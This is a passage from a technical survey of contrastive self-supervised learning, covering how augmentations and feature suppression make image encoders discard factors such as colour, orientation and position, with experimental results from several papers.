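AnInfoNCE still recovered more of the factors than InfoNCE, but its $R^2$ was less than half its earlier value, and it misclassified twice as many digits as InfoNCE. The trade-off can occur without a ResNet or a very large output, although both could make it worse on ImageNet. The factors here are the autoencoder's ten latent values, which may not match properties a person would name, such as slant or thickness.

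### Changes with two peaks

The theorem assumes that each factor of the second view follows a bell curve around its value in the first view, apart from the normalization that keeps the vector of factors at length 1. Rusak and colleagues checked this assumption by training a new autoencoder on MNIST digits that they had cropped and flipped at random. They encoded many augmented copies of one digit and plotted their positions along each latent dimension. Most dimensions did not follow the assumed curve, and some had two separate peaks. Across the whole dataset, the autoencoder's latent values do follow a bell curve, because its training pushes them towards one.

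Flips alone could produce two peaks. Let the factor $a$ describe which way a digit faces, so that mirroring the image turns $a$ into $-a$. If each view has an even chance of being mirrored, and $a$ otherwise changes as the theorem assumes, then

$$p(a^+\mid a)\propto e^{-\Lambda(a^+-a)^2}+e^{-\Lambda(a^++a)^2}.$$

Reversing the sign of $a$ or $a^+$ leaves this expression unchanged, so the direction a digit faces doesn't help identify its partner. AnInfoNCE scores candidates by a weighted squared distance, and it can fit this distribution closely only if the encoder outputs $|a|$. Keeping the direction doesn't improve the fit for any choice of weight. Learned weights can preserve a factor that augmentation changes a lot only if that factor is still useful for matching.

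Real augmentations also break the assumption that training and test images have the same distribution, since the encoder trains on augmented images but is later used on unaltered ones. Rusak and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish augmented from unaltered images, and their accuracy was 99.1% on MNIST, 99.2% on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on ImageNet. In a synthetic test, they concentrated the training data around one pole of the sphere and the test data around the opposite pole. Recovery worsened as the two sets became easier to distinguish.

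They conclude that the mismatch harms the vectors. But the synthetic result is hard to apply to photographs, because a classifier may recognise an augmented photograph by slight traces of resizing that matter little for the latent factors. InfoNCE also trains on augmented images and faces the same mismatch, so it alone can't explain why AnInfoNCE is worse at recognising classes.

### One augmentation or several

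Causal3DIdent, the dataset of rendered objects, allowed a comparison on more complex images with known factors. Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with eleven outputs, one more than the number of continuous factors, because fixing the length of the output uses up one degree of freedom. They made views with combined augmentations, with a single augmentation, or by changing the true factors directly. The table gives class accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.14, and the average $R^2$ of a non-linear regression from the outputs to the factors:

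| How the views differ | Class, InfoNCE | Class, AnInfoNCE | $R^2$, InfoNCE | $R^2$, AnInfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined augmentations | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Small crops only | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Large crops only | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Rotation of the image only | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Colour jitter only | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Factors changed directly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
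| Positions changed directly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Rotations changed directly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Hues changed directly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

The trade-off appears only in the top row. With any single augmentation, AnInfoNCE improved both class accuracy and recovery, though recovery improved negligibly under rotation. With direct changes, it recovered far more than InfoNCE and still identified every class.

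These results are limited evidence for AnInfoNCE, because single augmentations mostly produce poor encoders. InfoNCE had relied on shortcuts such as background hue, and AnInfoNCE's improvement on crops and rotation still left class accuracy below 0.5. With combined augmentations, InfoNCE reached a class accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.84 for AnInfoNCE. AnInfoNCE had done better with colour jitter alone, where its class accuracy was 0.98 and its $R^2$ was 0.85, compared with 0.65 for combined augmentations. InfoNCE improved on both measures. AnInfoNCE was therefore not simply losing class information in exchange for keeping more of everything else.

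Training with a single augmentation does not solve the problem for photographs. When Rusak and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with colour jitter alone, class accuracy fell to 48.6%, compared with 90.9% for InfoNCE with the full recipe. They think the high score for jitter on Causal3DIdent reflects a limitation of that dataset. On the same dataset, von Kügelgen and colleagues had measured a class accuracy of only 0.42 with colour distortion, using eight outputs instead of eleven, so the score may also depend on details of the set-up.

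Linear recovery was much weaker throughout. Even with direct changes to the factors, a linear regression from AnInfoNCE's outputs reached an $R^2$ of only 0.38, compared with a non-linear $R^2$ of 0.94. The theorem guarantees linear recovery for factors that lie on a sphere, but the factors in Causal3DIdent fill a cube. The encoder has to bend the cube to fit it onto a sphere, which could preserve the information but make it harder to recover linearly.

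Rusak and colleagues suspect that combined augmentations need something more complex than a diagonal matrix of weights. Adding off-diagonal entries to the matrix would not be enough. These describe factors that change together, as an object's size and position might under cropping, but rotating the axes of the sphere can always make the matrix diagonal again, and the theorem then applies to the rotated factors. The difficulty must therefore come from changes that no single matrix can describe, such as changes whose distribution has two peaks or whose size differs from image to image.

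### Batch size and very stable factors

Even if augmentations did change the factors as assumed, AnInfoNCE might have too few negatives to learn from. Augmentation hardly alters an object's class or shape, so these factors probably have very large entries in $\Lambda$. Positive pairs are then so close together that random negatives are almost never comparably close.

The effect grows quickly as the entries increase. With ten factors that all have an entry of 25, about one in 23,000 random negatives is as similar to the anchor as an average positive. With entries of 75, the rate falls to about one in 2.7 million. In synthetic tests by Rusak and colleagues, the similarity distributions of positive and negative pairs overlapped at 25 but were completely separate at 75, which makes finding the positive trivial.

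Larger batches help because they contain more negatives that happen to lie close to the anchor. Longer training helps too, but with all entries at 75 and batches of 4,000, the number of steps needed to reach a given $R^2$ grew exponentially with the number of factors. The encoder learned the factors in sudden jumps separated by long flat stretches. If training stops during a flat stretch, it could look finished while some factors are still missing.

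Rusak and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that contrastive learning works even though practical augmentations often produce no significant overlap, perhaps because the network's architecture favours sensible solutions. If so, a shortage of close negatives may harm a ResNet less than it harms the small networks in the synthetic tests.

The shortage could still explain part of the MNIST result. The encoder and training procedure stayed the same, but the augmentations may have left some factors far more stable than the controlled changes did, in which case the same training would no longer have been enough. Rusak and colleagues list a wrongly shaped distribution and very high concentration as possible causes, but do not estimate how much each contributes.

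### Is readout a poor proxy?

AnInfoNCE may never have recovered much on photographs, even though augmentation readout suggests it did. On their project page, Rusak and colleagues justify this measure by treating augmentation as a stand-in for sampling from the true conditional distribution of positives. But their classifiers only had to detect whether a change had occurred, which can be possible even when a vector represents the factor itself poorly.

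The measure can mean little for an individual factor, as the ImageNet greyscale scores show. InfoNCE's backbone scored 98.7% for greyscale but only 68.0% for hue, so its features evidently captured whether a photograph had colour much better than they captured a shift from one colour to another.

The trade-off does not depend on this proxy, however. Rusak and colleagues measured recovery of the true factors on Causal3DIdent and of the autoencoder's factors on MNIST, and in both cases recovery improved while class accuracy fell. On MNIST, readout and $R^2$ also rose together. The proxy therefore seems to indicate the right direction of change, but the 22.8-point gain on CIFAR-10 can't be converted into an amount of recovered hue or brightness.

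### Is the assumed distribution wrong?

Much of the evidence points to a mismatch between the augmentations and the loss. Replacing controlled changes with augmentations was enough to create the trade-off on both MNIST and Causal3DIdent. Contrastive losses in general have a similar limit. The similarity measure has to match the distribution that produced the positive pairs, so according to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, a contrastive loss identifies only the generative model for which it was built.

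*A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows the problem for Gaussian data and linear encoders, where exact calculation is possible. With enough output dimensions, the standard approach learns the correct average of one view given the other, but not the covariance around that average, which describes how much each property varies and which properties vary together. A modified approach can learn both for one of the two views.

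*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limit of AnInfoNCE, which allows factors to vary by different amounts but assumes that each factor's amount is the same for every input. Zhang and colleagues prove that this assumption can't hold between the two learned vectors in a common case, where the factors lie in ordinary flat space, the noise added to them is the same everywhere, and the encoder maps them onto a sphere without losing any locally. Such an encoder has to stretch the space of factors more in some places than in others, like a flat sheet wrapped around a globe. The noise between the two vectors therefore depends on the input, even though the noise in the factors does not.

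AdaSSL gives the loss an extra variable $r$ that describes what changed between the two views. During training, a network estimates $r$ from both views, and a second function uses it to edit the first view's vector before the comparison with the second. For a mirrored digit, $r$ could record whether the second view faces the other way. Once $r$ is known, only one of the two peaks is left, so the encoder can keep the direction and still match the views. A penalty limits how much information $r$ may contain, because otherwise $r$ could copy the second view's vector.

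On videos, AdaSSL preserved information about objects' random accelerations that other methods discarded, and it did not reduce class accuracy, so better recovery doesn't always make accuracy worse. But Zhang and colleagues designed AdaSSL for naturally occurring pairs, such as successive video frames, and argue that augmentations imitate natural changes poorly. Their result doesn't show whether AdaSSL would remove AnInfoNCE's loss of accuracy under the SimCLR recipe.

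In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) respond to such mismatches by calling for an identifiability theory grounded in experiments, which they name Singular Identifiability Theory. It would cover what existing theorems leave out, including training that stops before the optimum, finite batches, and the effects of architecture and initial weights. Two of the four authors, Patrik Reizinger and Wieland Brendel, also worked on AnInfoNCE. The paper states that even after that work, researchers do not understand dimensional collapse or know how to mitigate it, and cannot explain why the projector helps.

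The theory does not exist yet, so Reizinger and colleagues propose a research programme. One proposal is to study batch size by comparing InfoNCE, which computes its loss on one batch at a time, with DIET, a related method that computes its loss over the whole dataset. Identifiability theorems exist for both, so they suggest the comparison could show what is lost by using small batches.

### Does class accuracy reward discarding?

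A wrong assumption about how positive pairs are distributed can't fully explain AnInfoNCE's lower classification accuracy, because InfoNCE is more accurate even though it makes the less realistic assumption that all factors vary equally. InfoNCE is also a special case of AnInfoNCE, so AnInfoNCE's lowest possible loss is no higher than InfoNCE's. If a better fit to the positive pairs produced better vectors for classification, AnInfoNCE should have been more accurate on photographs.

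Chen and colleagues tuned the SimCLR recipe for object recognition, not to preserve every factor. Under InfoNCE, keeping colour increases the loss because it moves the representations of an image's two views apart. AnInfoNCE reduces this penalty by giving the colour outputs a small weight. The encoder can then use the remaining colour information to tell images apart, so it has less need to recognise objects.

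No experiment has isolated this mechanism, but it is consistent with the large drop in class accuracy after the ImageNet projector. In a workshop version of their paper, Rusak and colleagues also conclude that contrastive learning extracts exactly the shortcut features that separate positives from negatives.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues distinguish an invariance account of contrastive learning, in which it helps by removing nuisance factors, from a recovery account, in which it helps by reconstructing the factors that generated the data. They consider the recovery account more complete, but the trade-off on photographs fits the invariance account better. So does InfoNCE's result on Causal3DIdent with direct changes to the factors, where it identified every class with an average $R^2$ of only 0.24.

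Discarding information is useful only if the task doesn't need it. In the controlled MNIST experiment, InfoNCE became less accurate as it lost the style factors. Rusak and colleagues had assigned five of the autoencoder's ten latent dimensions to style without regard to whether they help to tell a 4 from a 9. SimCLR's augmentations, by contrast, mostly change factors that object recognition doesn't need.

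## Digits pasted on photographs: features lost without being augmented

Uneven augmentation explains why an encoder drops hue when the two views differ in hue, but not why the encoder of von Kügelgen and colleagues lost nearly everything about an object's rotation when both views showed the object at the same angle. An encoder may also drop features that both views share if another shared feature is enough to tell images apart. Researchers call this feature suppression, and they call the feature the encoder relies on a shortcut, especially when it is useless for later tasks.

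### Pasted digits and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built images with two competing features. They pasted copies of a handwritten digit in nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph and then applied the usual SimCLR augmentations, so both views contained the same digit and the same object. They varied the number of different digit images to control how much information the digit carried about which photograph a view came from.

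As the number of digit images grew, a linear probe on SimCLR's vectors became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising ImageNet objects. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with labels on the same pictures hardly changed, so the digits were not simply hiding the objects. Batch size and projector depth had almost no effect on the trade-off.

A second experiment added channels to the usual red, green and blue. Each extra channel held a single 0 or 1, repeated at every pixel, and together these channels encoded a random number for the image. The augmentations changed only the colour channels, so both views carried the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 random bits were enough to make SimCLR ignore the colour channels completely. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a memory of past negatives did not prevent this. A variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct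 its input, was affected much less.

The random bits are an extreme case of unevenness, since they never change within a positive pair and almost everything else does. But a single bit is just as stable as fifteen, so stability can't explain why adding bits does more damage. Adding bits does make images easier to tell apart by their bits alone.

The third experiment used two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One was always 20 pixels wide, and Chen, Luo and Li enlarged the other. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier for the small digit, in per cent:

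| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, $\tau=0.05$ | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, $\tau=0.2$ | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

SimCLR's accuracy for the larger digit never fell below 97%. With sixteen digits of equal size on the canvas, SimCLR still scored at least 96%, so crowding alone does little harm. Cropping, however, treats the two digits unequally. A crop can miss a 20-pixel digit altogether but will nearly always catch part of an 80-pixel one, so uneven augmentation may explain some of the lost accuracy for the smaller digit.

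*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) repeats the test on photographs with a random patch in the top left corner, covering a ninth of the image. The table shows linear probe accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy with the patch:

| Dataset | SimCLR | Masked autoencoder | Zero-flow encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 70.2% → 10.0% | 55.5% → 56.1% | 49.8% → 52.2% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 31.1% → 0.5% | 19.0% → 18.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |
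| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 15.3% → 0.1% | 8.3% → 8.1% | 6.2% → 7.0% |

With the patch, SimCLR did exactly as well as guessing on all three datasets. Images reconstructed from its vectors showed the patch and almost nothing else. The patch barely affected the masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of an image, or the zero-flow encoder, which learns a summary of one view that keeps all of that view's information about the other. Despite its sensitivity to shortcuts, SimCLR was the most accurate of the three on clean images, so it has an advantage when the augmentations suit the data. The SimCLR and zero-flow encoders had only three convolutional layers, which accounts for the low scores on ImageNet.

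### Many ways to reach a low loss

A few bits can greatly reduce the loss because they rule out most of the other images in a batch. In a batch of 1,024 images, an image shares a 4-bit number with about 64 others, a 10-bit number with about one other, and a 15-bit number with almost none. Suppose an encoder reads only the bits, separates different numbers perfectly and guesses among images with the same number. Its loss is about 4.9 with 4 bits, 0.9 with 10 and 0.03 with 15, compared with 7.6 for guessing among all candidates. With 15 bits, learning to recognise the object could reduce the loss by at most 0.03.

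Larger batches contain more images with the same number, but each extra bit requires a batch twice as large. Chen, Luo and Li point out that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, larger than most datasets. They conclude that contrastive learning relies on augmentation to remove uninformative features that are easy to learn.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that encoders that keep different features can all reach the lowest possible contrastive loss. Suppose the factors are independent and each is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. An encoder that outputs only the first factor gives both views of an image the same vector and spreads different images evenly, so it minimises the loss when there are unlimited negatives. An encoder that outputs only the second factor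 does too, so an optimal encoder can keep or discard any given factor.

This revises the explanation in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020), which attributes suppression to local minima, where training gets stuck before reaching the best solution. Local minima may well contribute, but better optimisation would not eliminate suppression. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) builds on the newer result and attributes suppression to the push term, which any evenly spread feature can satisfy.

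An encoder with a lower loss can represent some features worse. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten values for each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with pasted digits, those with a lower loss also tended to represent the digits better and the objects worse.

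### Making the task harder

If encoders favour easy features because those are enough to solve the matching task, a harder task should make them learn others. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the temperature and by choosing negatives that resemble the anchor. On the easy task, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Making the task harder improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Lowering the temperature also preserved information about the small digit in the two-digit experiment.

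A second theorem explains the trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives have the same colour, colour doesn't help to identify the positive. In the limit of many negatives, every encoder that minimises the loss on such batches discards colour. Hard negatives have a similar effect in identifiability theory. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) uses this effect by training in stages. Each stage draws its negatives from images that the encoder has so far grouped together, which pushes the encoder towards features it has not yet learned. The method also preserves the features learned in earlier stages.

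Robinson and colleagues wanted to avoid the trade-off within a single run. Their method, implicit feature modification, moves the positive's vector away from the anchor and the negatives' vectors towards it, by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. These are the small shifts that increase the loss most. They turn the loss into

$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\ln\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}},$$

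where $s^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the similarities of the positive and the negatives to the anchor. Training uses the average of this loss and ordinary InfoNCE.

For a positive with similarity 0.8 and negatives with similarities 0.4, 0 and −0.4, ordinary InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1 gives the positive a probability of 0.98, so the pull on it has a weight of only 0.02. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability falls to 0.88 and the weight rises to 0.12. This leaves more loss to reduce on this pair, and the encoder can reduce it by using a second feature.

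On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. Gains elsewhere were modest, with accuracy on ImageNet100 rising from 80.4% to 81.1% at best and the $R^2$ for one measure of lung function on lung scans rising from 0.57 to 0.62. Applying the shifts is algebraically the same as counting every negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, or about seven times in the example, whichever features the encoder relies on, although Robinson and colleagues describe the shifts as removing the features in use.

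A recent audio experiment tests the role of negatives when no augmentation alters the relevant feature. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, trained a model to match audio clips with their captions. Adding a large collection of spoken words to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognising keywords from 13% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion from 35% to 21%. Emotion accuracy did not change after further training on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound. Training on only 7,442 clips of actors speaking twelve fixed sentences in different emotional tones raised it to 51%.

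Tonmoy argues that a model learns an attribute only if it needs that attribute to tell the negatives apart. A model can match a caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" by the ducks. When every actor speaks the same sentences, the model has far fewer cues besides tone of voice. To test this, Tonmoy replaced the 25,392 different captions of the 29,428 clips with 16 that described little except the emotional tone. Emotion accuracy rose from 22% to 31% on average over three runs, and keyword accuracy fell slightly. Filling each batch with similar captions had not helped.

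The replacement shows that the audio already contained usable information about emotion. But the new captions left out the ducks, so clip and caption no longer shared the scene. The test therefore changed the positive pairs as well as the negatives. Accuracy rose much less on recordings of improvised speech, from 20.4% to 22.3%.

### A preference for simple solutions

When several encoders reach the lowest loss, the training method determines which one results. Gradient descent tends towards simple solutions, which is called simplicity bias. The low-rank bias of two-layer linear networks is related. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) work out how simplicity bias would affect a linear encoder, defining "simple" as having the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

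In their model, every input has a class feature, a subclass feature and one of several irrelevant features, such as a background. Augmentation redraws the noise and leaves all these features unchanged. The encoder has $p$ outputs, too few to represent every feature, and is trained with a contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE. The theorem uses a list containing the variance of each feature across the dataset and an entry of 1 for the encoder's constant offset. If the class feature's variance is not among the $p$ largest entries, the simplest optimal encoder ignores the class feature.

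Suppose the class feature has variance 0.64, the subclass feature has variance 1, and two background features have variances 0.8 and 0.7. An encoder with four outputs uses them for the offset, the subclass and both backgrounds, and drops the class entirely. It would keep the class if it had a fifth output or if the class variance were above 0.7. Because the augmentation treats all the features alike, this example shows loss without uneven augmentation more clearly than any of the pasted-digit experiments.

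Other encoders with the same minimal loss do keep the class feature. The inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, so different weights can produce identical vectors for the whole training set and still respond differently to new images. In simulations, encoders trained by gradient descent behaved like the simplest solution and lost the class feature once a competing feature had higher variance. Xue, Joshi and colleagues do not prove that this always happens, and theorists still disagree about which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours in such problems.

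The theory predicts that more output dimensions reduce suppression. With two random bits added to CIFAR-10, widening a ResNet-18 from 4 to 128 units raised accuracy on the finer class labels from 34% to 77%. With one bit added to CIFAR-100, the same widening raised it from 12% to 39%. A wider network may also have more capacity in its other layers, so the random bits may not account for the whole difference.

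On MNIST with 15 random bits, a larger output did not help. Xue, Joshi and colleagues explain such cases with a second theorem, in which nearly every image has its own irrelevant feature, and augmentation disturbs the class feature, even if only slightly, but not the irrelevant ones. The simplest solution then ignores the class, however large the output is. Unlike the first theorem, this one assumes uneven augmentation.

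They advise designing augmentations that disrupt the irrelevant features, which can be difficult when nobody knows what those features are. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) still treats suppression as an open problem for images of blood cells used to diagnose leukaemia, and proposes a different loss instead. Where labels exist, adding a supervised term to the loss can also help. It raised Xue, Joshi and colleagues' accuracy on MNIST with random bits from 61% to 79%.

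*Whence the Voice?* (2026) extends the account to videos with two sound sources, where the source that better matches the picture at the start of training suppresses the other. Most recent tests of simplicity bias use networks trained with labels. In one well-known test, each input combines a handwritten digit with a CIFAR photograph, and either one is enough to predict the label. Earlier work found that the networks' predictions depended on the digit alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task and finds that the strongest components of the trained networks do respond to the photograph. A network can therefore contain a feature that its predictions don't depend on, which is a reason to probe the vectors before calling a feature lost.

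*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted networks' preference towards either half of similar collages by changing only the activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit. Simplicity bias is therefore not inevitable under gradient descent, although with enough training the networks still came to rely mainly on the simple features. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) predict that supervised networks move from simple to complex features as data increase, once the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity. In contrastive learning that improvement can be close to zero, as it is for an encoder that already has 15 random bits.

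### Augmentations that sometimes destroy a feature

Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that when an encoder is meant to serve several tasks, augmentation should not always preserve every feature those tasks could need. Destroying a useful feature in some pairs keeps the encoder from learning it at the expense of others, and the encoder can still learn it from the remaining pairs. The name comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network.

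They point out that practitioners rarely seem to want complete invariance. Anyone who wanted an encoder to ignore colour could turn every image grey, but SimCLR does this only some of the time. Repeated brightness changes would eventually turn any image entirely black or entirely white, so an encoder completely invariant to them couldn't tell any two images apart.

For their experiments they used a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter images so as to make the contrastive task as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. They pasted shapes, digits or letters onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained SimCLR with either the viewmaker or the standard augmentations. The viewmaker learned to scribble over the pasted symbols in many of the views, often making them unreadable. The table gives linear probe accuracy, in per cent:

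| Pasted symbol | Photograph, viewmaker | Photograph, standard | Symbol, viewmaker | Symbol, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.2 | – | – |
| Shape | 79.8 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digit | 69.3 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| Letter | 71.9 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

With digits, the viewmaker did better on both tasks even though it kept destroying the digits. It reduced the suppression of the photographs, but accuracy on them still fell by 15 points, compared with 27 for the standard augmentations. With letters, the standard augmentations did better on the photographs. The viewmaker's advantage was larger for spoken digits over background noise. Its encoder recognised 61% of the digits and 97% of the background sounds, while an encoder trained by masking bands of frequency and time recognised 10% and 47%.

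According to the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the pasted symbols should have disappeared from the vectors, but ordinary SimCLR training does not meet the theorem's conditions.

Tamkin and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for a linear encoder. If one feature is already partly learned, adding noise to it makes the next step of gradient descent align the encoder better with every feature that it has barely learned. As with random bits, a reliable dominant feature identifies the positive and leaves little gradient for the others, and noise makes it less reliable. The theorem covers a single step and requires small weights. In simulations of full training runs, adding noise partway through considerably sped up learning of the weak features and only slightly hurt the dominant ones.

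We don't yet know how often an augmentation should destroy a feature. The viewmaker sets this rate only indirectly, through the limit on how much it can change an image, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest controlling the rate directly. All four of their datasets were synthetic, with the competing feature added on purpose, whereas in ordinary photographs nobody has marked which features compete.

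## Tasks that need the colour, orientation or position that training discards

In the linear model of Ziyin and colleagues, collapsing a direction could help or harm, depending on whether the task needed it. The same is true of image encoders used for tasks such as naming a flower, diagnosing a diseased leaf or locating a bird in a photograph. Several training methods preserve the colour, orientation or position that these tasks need, often without making the encoder worse at recognising ordinary objects.

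### Sharing only what the task needs

The case for discarding information comes from Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*. Their InfoMin principle recommends views that share as little information as possible, provided that each view still contains everything the task needs. For two views $v_1$ and $v_2$ of an image $x$ with label $y$, the best views solve

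$$\min\ I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y).$$

$I(a;b)$ is the mutual information between $a$ and $b$, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose the task is to tell mugs from jugs by their shape. If the views share both shape and hue, the encoder also keeps hue, and a classifier trained on few labelled examples may fit accidental patterns in it. Views that share only shape are ideal, while views that share neither give the classifier no useful information. As the views share less information, accuracy should therefore rise to a peak and then fall, forming an inverted U.

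Tian and colleagues looked for this curve by estimating mutual information from the InfoNCE loss $\mathcal L$, using the bound

$$I(v_1;v_2)\ \ge\ \ln(M+1)-\mathcal L.$$

The loss can't fall below zero, so the estimate can't exceed $\ln(M+1)$, however much information the views share. The estimate also depends on the network, so only the views varied within each comparison. In one test, the views were two 64-pixel patches of the same photograph, offset diagonally by 64 to 384 pixels along each axis. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 peaked at an offset of 128 pixels. On ImageNet, the best minimum crop area was 20%, compared with 8% in the SimCLR recipe, and accuracy also peaked at a particular strength of colour jitter. A stronger set of augmentations based on the principle reached 73.0% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

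Reducing the information that two views share is risky without knowledge of the task. Tian and colleagues used one colour channel of an image as the first view and the other two as the second, and trained a network to transform the image's colours so that the views shared as little information as possible. For images stored as brightness and colour differences, this lowered STL-10 accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. For images stored as red, green and blue, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.4% but varied widely between runs. Using 5,000 labelled images to train the network to preserve class information as well raised accuracy to 87.0% for the first format and 86.0% for the second.

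Another experiment shows directly how the best views depend on the task. Tian and colleagues made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a single later image that shared only chosen factors with the video. They then tested the encoder on three tasks:

| Factors shared by the views | Error, digit class | Error, background class | Error, digit position |
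|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |
| *Trained with labels* | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.9 pixels |

Guessing gives an error of about 90% for either class. Among the contrastive encoders, each task had its lowest error when the views shared the relevant factor. But when the views shared all three factors, the encoder learned the background and almost nothing about the digit, which is another case of feature suppression. Views that preserve every relevant factor are therefore not enough to train an encoder for several tasks.

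### Information that only one view contains

InfoMin assumes that both views contain everything the task needs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, examine what happens when they don't. They call a vector sufficient if it keeps all the information its view contains about the other view, and minimal if it keeps as little else as possible. They expect contrastive learning to approach a minimal sufficient vector, because each view's only training signal comes from the other.

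For a task $T$, they prove that such a vector $z_{\min}$ satisfies

$$I(v_1;T)=I(z_{\min};T)+I(v_1;T\mid v_2).$$

The last term is the task information that the first view contains and the second lacks. Suppose the task is to sort objects into red mugs, blue mugs, red jugs and blue jugs, all equally common. If the first view is in colour and the second is grey, the first view contains two bits of task information, but the minimal vector keeps only the one bit about shape. The best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although no task information would be lost if the task were only to tell mugs from jugs.

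The formula can also understate the loss. If augmentation completely randomises the hue of both views, neither view reveals the object's true colour, so the last term is zero. But users later give the encoder unaltered photographs, which show the true colour, and an encoder that ignores hue can't use it.

Wang and colleagues say they prove that the lowest achievable error is higher for minimal vectors than for other sufficient vectors. Their classification theorem is weaker than this claim, because it compares upper limits on the error, and a higher limit doesn't imply a higher error.

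As a remedy, they train a second network to reconstruct each view from its vector and add the reconstruction error to the contrastive loss. This rewards keeping information whether or not the other view shares it. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and then tested linear probes on several datasets:

| Dataset | SimCLR | With reconstruction | With extra spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.5% |
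| Flower species | 42.8% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 8.9% | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| Textures | 29.5% | 33.7% | 34.5% |
| Traffic signs | 92.4% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

Reconstruction raised accuracy on flowers by more than 11 points with no loss on CIFAR-10. The last column shows an alternative that replaces reconstruction with another term pushing vectors apart. It improved flower recognition just as much, so the results don't show which missing information mattered, or even that the vectors had lacked colour. The gain also shrank with more varied training data. After training on ImageNet, reconstruction raised flower accuracy only from 93.5% to 94.5%.

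When Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for up to 600 epochs, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose with longer training while average accuracy on the other datasets fell. This is consistent with the encoder gradually discarding information that CIFAR-10 didn't need. Too much weight on reconstruction also reduced accuracy, presumably because the vectors then kept irrelevant detail.

### Measuring the loss of colour and orientation

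A more direct test varies one augmentation and measures the property it changes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) did this for colour in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*. They trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10 with SimSiam, which predicts one view's vector from the other's and uses no negatives. As they strengthened the colour jitter, the vectors contained less information about the image's colour histogram, and accuracy at classifying flower species and types of food fell.

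Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, tested orientation with MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of vectors from earlier batches as negatives. A linear classifier had to identify which of four ways up an image was:

| Training on ImageNet100 | Orientation | Object class |
|---|---|---|
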